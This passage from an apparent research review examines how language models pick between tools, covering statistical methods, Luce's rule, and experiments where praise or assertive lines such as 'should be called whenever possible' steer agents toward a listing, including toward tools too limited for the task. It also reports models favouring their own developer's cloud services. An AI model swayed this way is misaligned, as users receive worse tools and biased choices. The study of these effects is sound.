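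A selection rate of 50% may come from near-even picks on every request or from consistent but opposite picks on different requests. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) measured first-token probabilities for choices between pairs of moral violations. When they averaged each model's probabilities over 12 sets of choices, four of the five models appeared to rank moral principles consistently, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

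Tool names complicate the method because most take up several tokens. If two names begin with the same token, as search_web and search_news might, the first token can't distinguish them. The experimenter then has to multiply the token probabilities along each name, up to and including the first token that differs. A model can also begin the same name with different tokens. GPT-4o usually started "Pampers" with the token "P" but sometimes with "Pamp", and a correct total has to include both. Experimenters can avoid shared first tokens when they make up the names, but not always when they use real product names.

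Reasoning before the call removes much of the benefit of reading probabilities instead of counting picks. Once a model has written that it will use calder_forecast, the probability of that name is close to 100%, so the experimenter must sample many pieces of reasoning, which takes nearly as much work as counting picks. Wasson and colleagues avoided the problem by running every model without reasoning, so their results may not hold for models that reason before they answer. Text before the choice also matters at temperatures other than 1, because the temperature affects what the model writes, which in turn affects the probabilities when it chooses.

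A closed interface may also return no token probabilities, or return them for ordinary text but not for the tool call. Asking the model to state its probabilities is not a substitute, since Sun and Zhang found that GPT-4o's stated probabilities differed markedly from how often it actually chose each option.

### Choosing a sample size

1. Decide whether the rate should describe only the requests in the study or similar requests in general. Set the margin, or the smallest difference that would matter.

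2. Run a pilot with about 50 requests, using every planned order and two or three repeats at the temperature of interest. If nearly all picks go to one tool, consider a stronger rival.

3. Average the target's picks for each request over the orders and repeats, and calculate the standard deviation of these averages. To compare two conditions, run both on the same requests and use the standard deviation of the differences between them.

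4. For a single rate, the number of requests is (1.96 × standard deviation / margin)². A standard deviation of 0.42 and a margin of 5 points require 272 requests. For a comparison, it is (2.8 × standard deviation / smallest difference)². If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting 10 points requires 196 requests. Both formulas assume as many orders and repeats as in the pilot.

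5. Use the two variances from the pilot to choose the number of repeats. One run per order is usually best when new requests are cheap. If only the requests in the study matter, the budget should go to repeats or token probabilities.

6. Allow for multiple tests. With five comparisons, replacing 2.8 with 3.4 is a safe choice and takes about half as many requests again.

7. If the study will report a score for the whole list, simulate a model that picks uniformly under the planned design. Add requests if its average score is close to the smallest unevenness of interest.

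8. Fix the number of requests before the main trials begin, because stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant produces more false positives. Use one model version, mix the conditions in random order, and calculate the final interval by resampling requests. If every pick is the same, use the Wilson interval with the number of requests as n. Twenty requests in two orders make 40 trials, but 40 picks out of 40 would then allow a true rate as low as 84%, not 91%.

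## Do pairwise results predict choices from a longer list?

Pairs of tools are easy to balance and analyse, but an agent often chooses from five or ten. To estimate how often each tool would be picked from a longer list, an experimenter can run trials with that list or calculate the rates from pairwise results. The calculation assumes that the odds of picking one tool over another stay the same whatever else is on the list, an assumption that often fails for language models.

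### From a table of wins to strengths

The Bradley-Terry model gives each tool one positive number, its strength. The strengths of two tools determine how often each beats the other:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A tool of strength 3 beats a tool of strength 1 in 75% of trials (odds of 3 to 1). Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so the analyst can set one tool's strength to 1 and measure the others against it.

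Researchers usually fit the strengths by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed wins most probable. With these values, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* to place political texts on a scale, for instance by how much fear of immigration they express, after a person or a language model has compared them in pairs.

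Suppose three tools meet in 100 trials per pair. The best-fitting strengths are about 4.2 for A, 1.45 for B and 1 for C.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 75% | 74% |
| B beats C | 60% | 59% |
| A beats C | 80% | 81% |

The fitted strengths can't match all three observed results exactly. A's odds against B are 3 and B's odds against C are 1.5, so A's odds against C should be 3 × 1.5, or 4.5. The observed odds are 4, close enough for sampling error to explain the difference. Three tools have three pairs and two free strengths, which allows one such check. Ten tools have 45 pairs and nine free strengths, which allows 36.

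The fit fails if a tool wins all its trials, because its estimated strength is then infinite. It also needs a chain of comparisons linking all the tools. If A is compared only with B, and C only with D, the data cannot show how A compares with C.

### Luce's rule and the duplicated tool

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that extends the same strengths to a list of any length:

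P(A is picked) = strength of A / sum of the strengths of all tools on the list

With the strengths above, a list of all three tools would give A 63% of the picks, B 22% and C 15%.

The rule also converts a pairwise odds ratio into a share of a longer list. Stacked praise multiplied GPT-5.4-nano's odds of picking a tool by about 23. If four plain tools each have strength 1 and an otherwise equal praised tool has strength 23, the praised tool's predicted share is 23/27, or 85%. In a list of ten, with nine plain tools, it would be 23/32, or 72%. The uncertainty range for the odds ratio, 14 to 48, gives shares of 78–92% for five tools. The ratio also depended heavily on the tool's slot. It was 5 in one slot and 130 in the other, which would give shares of 56% and 97% for five tools.

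Wang uses a rule of this form to study why providers add praise. In a five-tool registry where every provider praises its tool, Wang calculates that none would gain by stopping unless praise cost more than about 95% of what an equal share of the traffic is worth. Wang notes that extending the two-tool result to larger registries depends on the model's assumptions.

The main assumption is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under Luce's rule, the ratio of A's share to B's always equals the ratio of their strengths, so a third tool must take picks from both in proportion to their shares. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, trace the classic objection to the economist Gerard Debreu. Transport researchers know it as the red bus and blue bus problem. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and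 the bus company then adds an identical blue bus on the same route. Luce's rule predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. But drivers have no new reason to leave their cars, so half will probably still drive and the two buses will share the rest.

The same problem arises if a provider lists its tool twice. Suppose norvane_forecast and calder_forecast each get half of the picks, and Calder's developer publishes the same function again as calder_daily. Luce's rule predicts that each listing will get a third, which would raise Calder's total from 50% to 67%. If the model instead treats the two Calder listings as interchangeable, Norvane keeps its 50% and each Calder listing gets 25%. Every pair could split evenly in both cases, so no number of pairwise trials would show which will happen.

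### Ten descriptions in competition

Pairwise data can at least show whether one strength score per option accounts for the pairwise results. Faghih and colleagues ran all 45 pairings of ten versions of a tool's description: the original, eight with a single kind of edit, and one with a combined edit. The combined edit lengthens the description and adds the assertive sentence, a usage example, and claims that the tool is actively maintained, is trusted by OpenAI and has 100,000 users. They tested each pairing on ten models, with 1,316 cases per model.

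Averaged over the models, the assertive version beats the original by 81.8% to 7.3%, a ratio of 11.2. The combined version beats the original by 56.3% to 18.3%, a ratio of 3.1. If each version had a single strength, the assertive version should beat the combined one by 11.2/3.1, or about 3.6 to 1. Instead, the combined version narrowly won, 38.3% to 36.8%. Each pooled comparison includes more than 13,000 cases, so chance cannot explain the gap between the predicted and observed ratios.

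The original is only one possible link between the two versions. Each of the other seven edits also met both, and each gives its own prediction:

| Version used as the link | Predicted lead of assertive over combined |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 |
| Professional tone | 2.3 |
| Name-dropping | 2.2 |
| Casual tone | 2.1 |
| Active maintenance | 1.9 |
| Numerical claim | 1.7 |
| Usage example | 1.3 |
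| Lengthening | 1.1 |
| Observed directly | 0.96 |

If each option had a single strength, all nine figures would agree apart from sampling error. Instead, the predictions differ by a factor of more than three, and the assertive version is ahead in all eight.

Pooling could produce such a miss even if every language model followed the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, two models might both give the original a strength of 1 and the assertive version 9, while one gives the combined version 1 and the other gives it 81. On average, the original would lose to the assertive version 90% of the time and to the combined version 74% of the time, and the two edited versions would tie. The pooled results against the original would predict that the assertive version leads the combined version by about 3 to 1, which is close to the real error.

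In each of the ten models taken separately, the assertive version did worse against the combined one than the formula predicts, so pooling across models is not the whole explanation. The figures here are ratios of correct usage rates for five of the ten models.

| Model | Assertive to original | Combined to original | Assertive to combined, predicted | Assertive to combined, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
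| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 15 | 1.3 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.7 | 0.87 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 38 | 2.8 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

The prediction error for Qwen2.5-7B is small enough that chance might explain it, but the error for Hammer2.1-7B, a small open model trained for tool calling, is far too large to be explained by chance.

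Incorrect calls are another possible cause, because they do not count towards the rates. Llama-3.1-8B's two rates add up to 87% when the assertive version is paired with the original, but to only 31% when the combined version is, so the long combined description evidently led to many failed calls. These failures would cause a miss only if their rate depended on the rival, because a constant failure rate would lower the combined version's apparent strength by the same factor in every pairing. Failures also cannot explain Hammer2.1-7B's result, since its two rates add up to between 86% and 91% in all three pairings.

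Each model's figures are averages over 658 requests. A model might follow Luce's rule on each request but favour the combined version on some and the assertive version on others, which would distort its averages just as pooling across models does. An analyst who can estimate strengths for each request, for example from token probabilities, should apply the rule to each request and then average the predicted shares.

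Another possible explanation is that small differences matter more when the descriptions are otherwise alike. The assertive version only adds one sentence to the original, and that sentence may decide the choice because the model has nothing else to compare. The combined version differs from both in many ways. This would explain why the prediction made through the original is the worst, but not why the two changes of tone, which rewrite the whole description, also predict a clear lead. Trials that add the same sentence to increasingly different descriptions would test the idea.

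### Adding an option to the list

The most direct test of independence is to add an option and check whether the odds between the existing ones change. Rajput and colleagues did this in a preregistered study of Jev, a commercial decision model. Jev receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The researchers made 299,463 calls to Jev, most of them to sort customers' messages by what the customer wants.

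For each message, the researchers took the correct label and the wrong label that Jev rated highest. They measured the log-odds between these two alone, then again after adding a third option. This was an unrelated news topic, a random label, a label similar to the correct one, a label similar to the wrong one, or a paraphrase of the wrong one. They tried every order of the three options and made repeated calls to separate real shifts from Jev's random variation. The main analysis covers 573 messages on which Jev was not already nearly certain.

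Every kind of addition changed the odds. Even the news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2. The researchers had already subtracted random variation from this estimate, which was 0.15 to 0.17 in the same comparison. Similar labels shifted the log-odds by up to 0.32, and the paraphrase shifted them by up to 0.52.

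The paraphrase plays the part of the blue bus. When the researchers listed it last, the average probabilities were between the two theoretical predictions:

| Option | Before | Luce's rule | Full substitution | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 65.6% | 49% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Wrong label | 34.4% | 25.5% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Its paraphrase | – | 25.5% | 17.2% | 12.4% |

The correct label lost almost no share, so Luce's rule fails badly here. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the share it split with the original wording, when it would have got half if the two were interchangeable. If tools follow the same pattern, a developer who listed a reworded copy of a tool would mostly divert calls from the original.

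The distortion grew with the length of the list. When the list was padded with unrelated options, the typical shift was 0.26 for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A shift of 1.02 changes the odds between the same two labels by a factor of nearly three. Padding with labels from the same field caused smaller shifts, up to 0.80.

Jev is not a tool-calling agent, and its task has correct answers, whereas choosing between equivalent tools does not. A comparison in the same study is more relevant to tool choice. The researchers gave all the options to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, in its prompt and read the probability of each option's name. Adding one option typically shifted Qwen's log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10, considerably more than it shifted Jev's. A third model scored each option without seeing the others, and its odds hardly moved. An agent choosing from a list of tools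 resembles Qwen in this respect, because its prompt contains every listing.

Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option also kept the scores almost constant, but the highest-scoring option was right 8.7 percentage points less often. Asking about each tool separately might similarly produce strengths that don't depend on the list but fail to predict what the model picks when it sees the whole list.

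### Changing the make-up of a tool list

Blankenstein and colleagues shortened a list of five sentiment-analysis tools by keeping the most popular tools, the least popular tools or a random selection. The bias scores depended more on which tools were left than on how many. This finding comes from only one group of tools and one model, Qwen3 235B.

This result does not by itself contradict Luce's rule. Suppose five tools have strengths of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The rule predicts a 67–33 split between the two strongest and an even split between the two weakest, so the bias score depends on which tools are compared, even though each tool's strength stays the same. Testing the rule requires comparing the ratio of the same two tools' shares across several lists, and the published bias scores don't give those ratios.

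Their experiments with descriptions come closer to a test. They swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each of six groups, and the effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices varied widely. In one group, the two tools' selection rates reversed. In another, the least popular tool gained only modestly, and the shares of tools with unedited descriptions also changed. In a third, little changed.

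Luce's rule allows the shares of unedited tools to change, but only by a common factor. For example, if the two edited tools together lose strength, the shares of the other three might each grow by 20%. A change in the ratios among those three would violate the rule. Blankenstein and colleagues describe the second group's choices as reconfigured, which suggests such a change, but they do not test the ratios.

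The researchers also scrambled the most popular tool's description. In one group, its share fell almost to zero and a single competitor took the lost picks. In two other groups, the lost picks spread across several competitors. Under Luce's rule, one competitor can take nearly all the lost picks only if it already had nearly all the picks that didn't go to the most popular tool.

Wang's exploratory trials include both pairs and lists of five tools, each with one sales-heavy listing. The next table shows the five-tool results predicted from the pairwise shares, assuming the other four tools are plain and equally strong.

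| Model | Share in pairs | Predicted share of five | Observed share of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 84% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82% | 54% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 34% | 47% |

Every observed share is higher than predicted. Partial substitution would produce this result, because four similar plain listings would compete mainly with one another and take less from the one that stands out. With full substitution, the standout listing's share would be the same in the longer list as in the pairwise trials.

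The comparison is rough because the pairs covered five kinds of task and the lists only three. Based only on the three tasks where sales language worked best in pairs, the predictions would be 91% for DeepSeek-V3, 97% for o4-mini and 100% for GPT-5.4-mini, so most of the discrepancy could come from the choice of tasks. Claude's prediction would fall to 30%, but using its 89% share in the two tasks where it showed little slot preference would give 67%. Wang did not run GPT-5.4-nano on longer lists, so its prediction of 85% is untested.

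### Modelling the whole list

An experimenter can avoid extrapolating from pairs by testing the longer list directly and estimating what affects the choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* does this for shopping agents. Three models each chose from pages showing eight products in two rows of four. The pages covered eight kinds of product, such as staplers and washing machines, with 500 random versions of each page. The researchers randomised the products' positions, added tags such as "Sponsored" at random, and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

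They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score:

score = position effect + tag effects + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product effect

The share of each product follows from the scores of all eight:

P(product is picked) = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over the eight products

The product effect covers everything that the experimenters did not vary, such as the brand. The exponential of a score is a strength in Luce's sense, so each change to a product multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. These factors follow from the published estimates:

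| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| First column instead of fourth | 0.74 | 3.1 | 0.77 |
| "Sponsored" tag | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Price higher by 10% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Twice as many reviews | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

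An "Overall Pick" tag would raise a product's share from 10% to about 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. All three models picked products in the top row more often, but the best column varied by model. Position still affected choices when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, which is closer to the input a model gets when it chooses a tool.

The same method would work for tools. An experimenter could randomise the slot, the praise and the wording of each input in lists of five, then estimate all the effects together. The score can also include interactions, such as the one between praise and slot that would be needed to fit Wang's results for nano.

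A conditional logit still assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a tag raises one product from 10% to 20%, the formula makes every other product lose the same fraction of its share, about 11%, whether or not it is a close substitute. The shopping study always showed all eight products of a kind together, so its data cannot show how choices change when one is missing. Its estimates describe those lists well, but the study does not establish that they apply to other lists.

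Experimenters can test this by giving the language model random subsets of the tools, fitting the scores on some subsets, and predicting its picks on the rest. If a tool loses more picks than predicted when a similar tool is present, a nested logit may fit better. A nested logit groups similar options, so a new option takes more picks from its own group than from the others.

### What each design costs

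Comparing K tools in all pairs and both orders takes K(K − 1) calls per request, while a full rotation of one list takes K. Each call with a longer list includes more text, so the two methods differ less in total input text than in number of calls.

| Tools | Calls, all pairs | Calls, rotated list | Listings sent, all pairs | Listings sent, rotated list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 25 |
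| 10 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 100 |
| 18 | 306 | 18 | 612 | 324 |

For their five-tool groups, Blankenstein and colleagues needed 500 calls for 100 requests, where pairs would have taken 2,000. Faghih and colleagues' 45 pairings took 59,220 cases per model, and rotated lists of all ten versions would have taken 6,580 for the same requests. But the pairs contain only up to twice as many listings in total, so a provider that charges by prompt length may charge less than twice as much for them. The request and system prompt add to the cost of every call, which favours the longer list because it needs fewer calls.

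Pairwise designs need far fewer comparisons if each tool is compared with only some of the others. Licht and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons then grows in proportion to the number of items instead of its square. One of their datasets, of statements by members of the US Congress, has 3,499 texts and 38,348 compared pairs, out of about 6.1 million possible pairs. Each text was compared with about 22 others. This approach uses a single strength for each tool to predict the results of the missing pairs, so it is risky for tools whose descriptions differ in the way that Faghih and colleagues' did.

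The two designs also give different information on the same budget. If one tool gets 90% of the picks from a list of ten, the other nine split the remaining 10%, and estimating their order would take very many trials. Pairwise trials among those nine would rank them quickly, but might not show how the favourite's picks would be divided among them if it were removed from the full list.

Head-to-head trials suit questions about two particular tools, such as whether a new description beats the old one or which of two rivals a model picks more often. They also help explain a choice, because the experimenter can vary one feature at a time. A provider that wants to predict its share of an agent's calls should test the lists that the agent receives, with the order of the tools rotated or shuffled. If those lists vary too much to test them all, the experimenter can estimate each tool's strength from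 pairs or random subsets, then check the predictions against some complete lists that were set aside. At least one of these lists should contain two very similar tools, since Luce's rule is most likely to fail there.

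## Does a high selection rate show a preference for the tool?

If a model picks one tool in 90% of balanced trials, the tool's provider can expect most of the calls on similar lists, but the rate alone doesn't establish why. The model may favor that tool or its provider regardless of how the listing is worded. It may respond to a phrase that would help any tool, or draw a reasonable conclusion from the facts in the listing. Training may also have given it a habit of choosing familiar names. The reason matters commercially because a rival can copy an effective phrase in minutes, which it can't do with a reputation.

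An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time and watching where the picks go.

| Explanation | Same facts in new words | Names swapped between tools | Request that only the rival can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning toward the tool or provider | Picks stay the same | Picks follow the name | Some picks stay with the favourite |
| Response to wording | Picks change | Picks stay with the wording | Some picks stay with the wording |
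| Reasonable inference | Picks stay the same | Little change, unless the name is informative | Picks move to the rival |
| Habit from training | Picks stay the same if the tool is still recognisable | Picks follow the familiar name or phrase | Some picks stay with the familiar tool |

The training explanation overlaps with the others, because a leaning toward a tool or toward certain phrases can itself come from training. Unlike the others, it predicts that a tool's selection rate will rise if the model trains on more text about that tool.

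### Changing the style and changing the claims

In Faghih and colleagues' trials, changing only the style of a tool's description made little difference. When GPT-4o rewrote descriptions in a professional or casual tone, GPT-4.1 used the new version about 1.1 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B used it slightly less often. Adding claims and instructions had much larger effects. The table gives the edited copy's correct usage rate divided by the original's.

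| Words added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "should be called whenever possible" | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| "the most effective function for this purpose" | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Both of these in one sentence | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| "actively maintained" | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| "maintained" | 4.80 | 1.04 |
| "Developed by Google" | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| "Trusted by over 10,000 users worldwide" | 1.25 | 1.02 |
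| "Trusted by over 10,000,000 users worldwide" | 1.27 | 0.98 |

The first row contains no information about the tool, so a model that responds to it is following an instruction, not showing that it likes the tool. The claims about maintenance and users do contain information, if they are true, but the two models used it inconsistently. GPT-4.1 responded strongly to the word "maintained", and Qwen did not. Raising the claimed number of users from ten thousand to ten million made no real difference to either model, although a reader who treated the number as evidence would give more weight to the larger one.

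Mentioning a famous company or person increased GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 9–44% and Qwen's by at most 6%. Both tools in each pair were copies of the same function, so none of these effects can be a preference for a particular tool. If the experimenter moved the mention to the other copy, the extra use would move to that copy too.

Wang compared praise with checkable information. Stacked praise added about 43 percentage points in both GPT-5.4 models, and a single superlative added 31 for nano and 39 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of the forecast grid, added 28 for nano and 40 for mini. The difference between the superlative and the specification was within the margin of error for both models, though mini's margin was about 11 points either way.

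So the models did not clearly favor checkable information over empty praise. This doesn't mean they ignored useful facts, because a grid resolution of 9 km is hard to judge when the rival's listing gives no resolution, and it matters little to someone asking whether to take an umbrella. A fairer test would use specifications that are relevant to the request.

Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment that used product descriptions instead of tools. The five language models in it chose GPT-4's descriptions over a person's 77–95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The models were therefore responding to something in the text that appealed less to people. If a developer has a language model write a tool's listing, any increase in picks may come partly from models' tendency to choose model-written text, instead of from clearer information.

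### Names, features and training

Real tools have names and histories that edited copies lack, so their selection rates could partly reflect a preference for a product. When Blankenstein and colleagues shuffled the names among the tools in *BiasBusters*, the models' picks did not consistently follow the names. If the names caused such a preference, the picks should have followed them.

When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the tools' names, descriptions and input explanations together, Gemini 2.5 Flash's picks became more uneven. Their total variation distance from an even split rose from about 0.37 to between 0.42 and 0.43. This unevenness can hardly reflect a preference for a product, because the model could no longer see the product's name or description. The researchers attribute it to leftover tendencies that are hard to interpret. Another possible cause is the names of the inputs,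 which they left intact and which Li and colleagues found can strongly influence picks.

Blankenstein and colleagues also tried to predict selection rates from seven features of each tool, including its age, its number of inputs, the promotional words in its description, and how closely its description matched the requests in meaning. Linear regression explained between 14% and 39% of the variance, depending on the model. These figures overstate how well the features predict selection. With 50 tools, seven columns of random numbers would explain about 14% on average, so the 14% for GPT-4.1 mini is no better than chance. The usual adjustment for the number of features reduces the highest figure from 39% to about 28%.

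The number of promotional words had almost no correlation with selection rate, which seems to conflict with Wang's results. But the feature only counted words such as "efficient" and "robust", the tools differed in many other ways, and fifty tools are too few to detect a moderate effect under those conditions. Wang's trials measured the effect of praise much more directly because the two descriptions were otherwise comparable.

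The unexplained variance includes everything the seven features left out, such as the exact names of the inputs and how well a tool suited particular requests, so it is not evidence of a hidden preference either.

Blankenstein and colleagues trained a model on invented blog notes, how-to guides and similar documents, and one service's selection rate rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Nearly all of the rise came in the first third of the training text, after which the rate was 12.2%. It was still 12.2% after two thirds.

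This supports the idea that exposure in training can change picks, but Blankenstein and colleagues compared the trained model only with its earlier state. Any further training that made the model's picks more even would also raise the selection rate of a tool that started at 0.6%, because an even split would give it 20%. Training a second copy of the model on similar documents about a different service would show how much of the rise came from training on documents about the original service.

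*Source Preference in the Wild* reports a more specific test of training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and is trained toward the better one. When the better answer came more often from a particular website, the model learned to favour that website. Balancing the pairs reduced an existing preference. The model had learned to treat the source as a sign of quality, so a habit from training can begin as a reasonable inference and persist where it no longer applies.

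### When the wording conflicts with the task

When two tools are equivalent, either choice serves the user, so a trial between them can't show whether a model would accept a worse tool because its listing is attractive. Wang therefore added praise to the listings of tools that were worse for the task. Even then, neither nano nor mini ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

Numeric limits gave a different result. In the four development applications where the praised tool's limit was too small, stacked praise raised nano's picks of that tool from 16% to 51%. The next table gives the results by application, with the two sealed applications last. Wang made this breakdown after seeing the data.

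| The task needs | Limit of the praised tool | Nano: no praise → praise | Mini: no praise → praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 50% → 80% | not tested |
| 15 search results | 5 results | 8% → 68% | 0% → 43% |
| 40 attendees | 5 attendees | 5% → 35% | 0% → 0% |
| 120 email recipients | 3 recipients | 0% → 20% | not tested |
| A 5-minute program run | 10 seconds | 8% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
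| 250,000 rows of data | 1,000 rows | 3% → 13% | 0% → 0% |

The file task results reflect confusion as well as the effect of praise. Nano picked the inadequate tool half the time even without praise, perhaps because the capable tool's limit was in gigabytes. The email task separates the effect of praise from confusion better. Without praise, nano always chose the tool that could reach 120 people, so it could evidently take the limit into account. With praise, it chose the tool limited to three people in a fifth of trials.

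Mini's failures in web search are similar. They are less serious if the limit applies to each call, because an agent could search three times to get 15 results, whereas it can't get around a file limit by making more calls.

Larger or different models do not always do better. In 75–100% of Wang's exploratory trials on a task that called for broad coverage, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.4-mini picked a promoted tool that returned five search results over one that returned ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 28%, but it picked a promoted tool with the wrong coverage in 18%, which the other three never did.

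Wang then moved the limits out of the prose and into separate labelled fields. These are nano's picks of the capable tool in the four development applications:

| Format of the limits | No praise for the weaker tool | Praise for the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Separate fields | 88% | 75% |

The fields raised nano's share of correct picks by 26 points when the descriptions contained praise, but made little difference when they didn't. Nano could usually compare limits written in prose, but praise in the same description interfered, and the fields reduced that interference. The fields did not help mini. Praise lowered its share of correct picks by 21 points when the limits were in prose and by 25 points when they were in fields, though these figures come from only two applications.

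Like praise, a field's name can outweigh what a user asks for. When a request involved copying someone in on an email, all five of Li and colleagues' models picked the only tool with an input for this. But when the researchers renamed that tool's address field `recipient_id`, three of the five picked the tool in only 53–67% of trials.

Those three models may still have been reasoning sensibly. If they read `recipient_id` as an internal code, they may have expected the call to fail and settled for an email without the copy. Ordinary two-tool trials support this interpretation, because the penalty for `recipient_id` disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of what the field should contain. If models had been reacting to the name alone, the penalty would have remained.

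### Is it sensible to trust a listing?

Faghih and colleagues argue that a model has no verifiable basis for judging a tool beyond its description. This also helps to defend the model's choice. If two tools look identical except that one claims to be the most effective, picking that one has no downside and may help. A person choosing between two unfamiliar plumbers might do the same.

The defence is stronger than a 90% selection rate suggests. Someone who always picks the option that looks better will pick the same one every time, even if the difference is tiny. A high selection rate between equivalent tools can therefore come from very weak evidence, and it doesn't measure how strongly the model trusts the claim.

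Trusting listings can also serve users well. In trials by Wang and colleagues, 72% of GPT-4o-mini's picks went to tools with rewritten descriptions. The rewrites corrected false statements, explained inputs and results, and stated when to use the tool, all of which a careful developer would want a model to notice. Each tool had a random identifier, so familiar names could not influence the choice.

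In separate trials, the researchers improved one aspect of a description at a time. Clearly explaining what the tool does and when to use it added 11.6 points, accuracy added 8.8, and complete information about inputs and results added 5.9. Conciseness added 1.5 points. The researchers report that difference as significant, but one that small could easily arise by chance with 1,000 requests per condition.

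The improved server's share was 78% for vague requests and 68% for detailed ones, as one would expect if the model relied more on the description when the request gave it less information. But all the improved descriptions were meant to match the servers' code, so the study cannot show whether the model would have relied as much on a confident false description.

The results on numeric limits are the best reply to the defence. In the email trials, nano also had a numeric limit to go on, and without praise it used that limit correctly every time. Adding praise that contained no facts made it choose a tool that could not do the job. Trust in the description can't justify that choice, because the same description stated the limit. However, this evidence comes from forced-choice trials on two small models, and the praised descriptions were also longer.

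Models can also discount praise when they have a reason to, though not consistently. In Wang's exploratory trials, adding a "Sponsored" label to the sales-heavy listing lowered its share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. But a general warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners had a detectable effect only on Claude, whose rate fell by 12 points.

### Does a model favour its own provider?

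Competitors would worry most about a model that prefers the products of the company that made it. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested for this preference in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* by asking 13 models to write code for 20 jobs that need an outside service, such as storing files or sending messages between programs. Several cloud companies offered a suitable service for each job.

Ten of the models came from companies linked to one of those services, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls. A Google model might choose a Google service simply because most programmers do, so the researchers subtracted the controls' rate of choosing the same company's services from each model's own rate.

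When writing single pieces of code, six of the ten linked models chose their own company's services significantly more often than the controls did. The largest difference was 18.8 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When models worked as agents and wrote ten connected files, that difference grew to 39.2 points, and all seven linked models tested this way favoured their own company. Showing them the alternatives did not consistently reduce the effect.

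Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google's services less often than the controls in single pieces of code, but 16.3 points more often as an agent. A fixed preference for Google would not explain this reversal. Early choices also influenced later ones. When the researchers supplied a first file that used a particular company's service, or named that company in the prompt, three models mostly stayed with that company in later files for unrelated jobs. This effect was 28 and 20 points larger, in the two versions of the test, when the company was the model's own developer.

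Catal and colleagues warn that none of this shows intent or proves that affiliation causes the choice. A company may train its models on more of its own documentation, which would make its services easier for them to use correctly. That advantage may matter less in a tool trial, where each listing supplies the inputs the model needs.

Other results also vary by company and product. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their AI assistant recommendations, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Google's models, however, recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. In Faghih and colleagues' trials, "Developed by OpenAI" multiplied GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 1.44, and "Developed by Google" multiplied it by 1.43, so GPT-4.1 did not noticeably favor OpenAI's name over Google's. Żatuchin likewise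 detected no advantage for text that a model had written itself, and estimates that any advantage is at most about 4 points.

### What evidence would justify the word "preference"?

"Preference" is harmless as shorthand for a selection rate above the share expected by chance. Using it to explain that rate requires evidence that the model's picks follow the tool or its provider when the rest of the listing changes. The simplest test is to swap the names of two real tools and leave their descriptions and inputs in place.

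Suppose a model picks tool A over tool B in 80% of trials. After the swap, the listing with A's description and B's name gets 70%. The log-odds are 1.39 with the original names and 0.85 with the names swapped. Half their sum, 1.12, is the effect of A's description and inputs, and half their difference, 0.27, is the effect of A's name. The description and inputs multiply the odds by about 3.1 and the name by about 1.3, so any tool with A's text would get most of the 80%. This calculation assumes that the two effects do not interact, which the experimenter can check with other descriptions.

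Even when a name attracts picks, the model may be using it to guess at missing facts. *Source Preference in the Wild* tested this with 12 models that searched for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared items from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared in the same list position. All 12 models favoured Walmart, for instance, and half avoided Expedia. Models picked an otherwise unchanged item more often when it had a favoured website's label than when it had a disfavoured one's. Adding information that the item lacked reduced this effect, so part of the apparent preference was a guess about quality.

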